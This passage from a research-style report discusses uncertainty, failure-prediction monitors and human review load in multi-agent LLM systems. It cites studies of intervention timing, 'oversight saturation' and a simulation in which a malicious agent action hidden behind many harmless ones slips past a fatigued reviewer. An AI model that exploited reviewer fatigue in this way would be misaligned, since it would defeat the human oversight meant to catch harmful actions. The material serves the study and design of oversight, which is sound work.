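The separate rating clearly beat a single score, but its F1 was barely higher than that of always asking on household tasks and much lower on shopping tasks. F1 does not count cases where the system correctly stays silent. With those cases included, the separate rating was right on about 68 percent of household requests and 49 percent of shopping requests, compared with 50 percent for always asking.

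The averages combine models that performed very differently. On household tasks, 94 percent of GPT-5.1's questions were necessary, but it missed about half of the incomplete requests. DeepSeek-v3.2 caught 93 percent of the incomplete requests, but about 40 percent of its questions were unnecessary. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 made GPT-5.1 miss almost every incomplete request, so an operator would have to tune the threshold for each model.

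The extra rating also slightly lowered average success across all five models and five task sets, from 28.6 percent with one confidence score to 27.0 percent with the separate rating. For GPT-5.1 on simulated websites, success fell from 32.1 to 19.2 percent. Matsnev found that agents often reasoned about whether the request was clear and reasoned little about the action. They were also overconfident with every method.

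The points on which the instances' proposals disagree are another clue, one that a single agent lacks. If the proposals differ in a detail the user never mentioned, such as the age of the files, the system can ask the user about it. It should ask once for the whole group, since five instances asking separately would waste the user's time.

### Predicting a failure and repairing it

A system could also try to correct the instances itself when a run looks likely to fail. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan et al., 2026) measured how well this works, starting with 1,864 runs by two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The runs covered household tasks, shopping tasks and AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. At every step except the last, the researchers tried inserting a message and let the agent continue to the end. The message could be the agent's reflection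 on its progress, a critic's feedback, an action chosen by a stronger model, or advice based on past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

On AppWorld, 14 measures of uncertainty together distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the measures that detected failure best on their own were not the best at finding the step where a message would help. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. In runs that a message could rescue, the agent's first error usually came in the last third, while the most helpful messages came in the middle, so finding the error was not a good way to decide when to send a message. Messages sent at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, out of 1.

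Li and colleagues then trained a monitor, VoS, to predict how much a message would change the result at each step. A "harm budget" limits how often the monitor interrupts successful runs, and they used training data to choose a target between 5 and 30 percent. The monitor can act during a run or roll a finished run back to an earlier step.

| Task and model | No messages | VoS after the run | VoS during the run |
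|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| Household, Gemma | 74.5 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| Household, Qwen | 52.5 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
| Shopping, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| Shopping, Qwen | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

The average gain was 7.8 points, but almost half of the total came from Qwen's two results on household tasks. Without them, the average is 4.9. The results also depended heavily on what the monitor learned to predict. When Li and colleagues trained it to predict failure instead of the benefit of a message, Gemma's score on AppWorld after a rollback was 69.3, hardly better than with no messages.

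In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that situations with the same risk of failure can differ in whether an intervention helps. On household tasks, training on the benefit of intervening instead of on failure reduced regret (the value lost by not making the best choice) from 0.51 to 0.09. The gains on two sets of reasoning questions were small. Because of the cost, they left out measures that require several samples per step, so the experiment did not test disagreement between instances.

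A simple calculation shows why a good alarm can make results worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the change in the success rate as

Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d

where p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r is the share of those that intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. Intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). Their critic predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94, yet on HotPotQA its interventions cut the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64 percent to 38.5 percent at best. On household tasks, where Qwen-3-8B failed about 89 percent of the time, the same critic helped slightly. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and d on about 50 tasks before using such a system.

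Their formula also applies to reopening a decision after a failed vote. In Mehta's experiment, the majority answer was right in roughly 70 percent of the cases that a unanimity rule refused, so p is about 0.3. If a second round corrected 30 percent of the wrong answers and spoiled 15 percent of the right ones, accuracy on these cases would fall by about 1.5 points, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one.

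### The load on human reviewers

Strict thresholds can create a lot of work for reviewers. Among the 10,000 refund requests in the earlier example, a threshold of four out of five would escalate about 1,700, and unanimity about 4,700. At two minutes each, that is 58 or 156 hours of review. Under unanimity, nearly four in five of the escalated refunds would be right, so the reviewer would approve most of them and could easily start approving them out of habit.

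*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation," in which repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they respond by reflex, and nobody may notice until a failure gets through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific problem. This suggests that the system should show reviewers exactly where the instances disagree. The same paper cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed human review in 39.2 percent of cases and the other in 29.6 percent, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much human review a system will need.

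*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a tiring reviewer to test whether escalating less could be safer. A language model scored the risk of 125 actions by a coding agent, and the system escalated those that scored above a threshold. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20 percent.

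| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and no real reviewers took part. The actions were also unusually hard to judge, which partly explains the high error rates. An attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue. In another simulation, when the system escalated 88 percent of routine actions, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones got past the reviewer 40 percent of the time. When the system escalated only 26 percent, no malicious action got through until there were about 100 harmless ones.

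Instances with the same weights can add to the load on human reviewers by becoming uncertain at the same moment. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. During the San Francisco power outage, they passed more than 7,000 dark lights, and the spike in requests created a backlog whose delays added to the congestion. The arrangement had worked in smaller outages. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about power outages so that they can cross more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it leaves more crossings without a human check.
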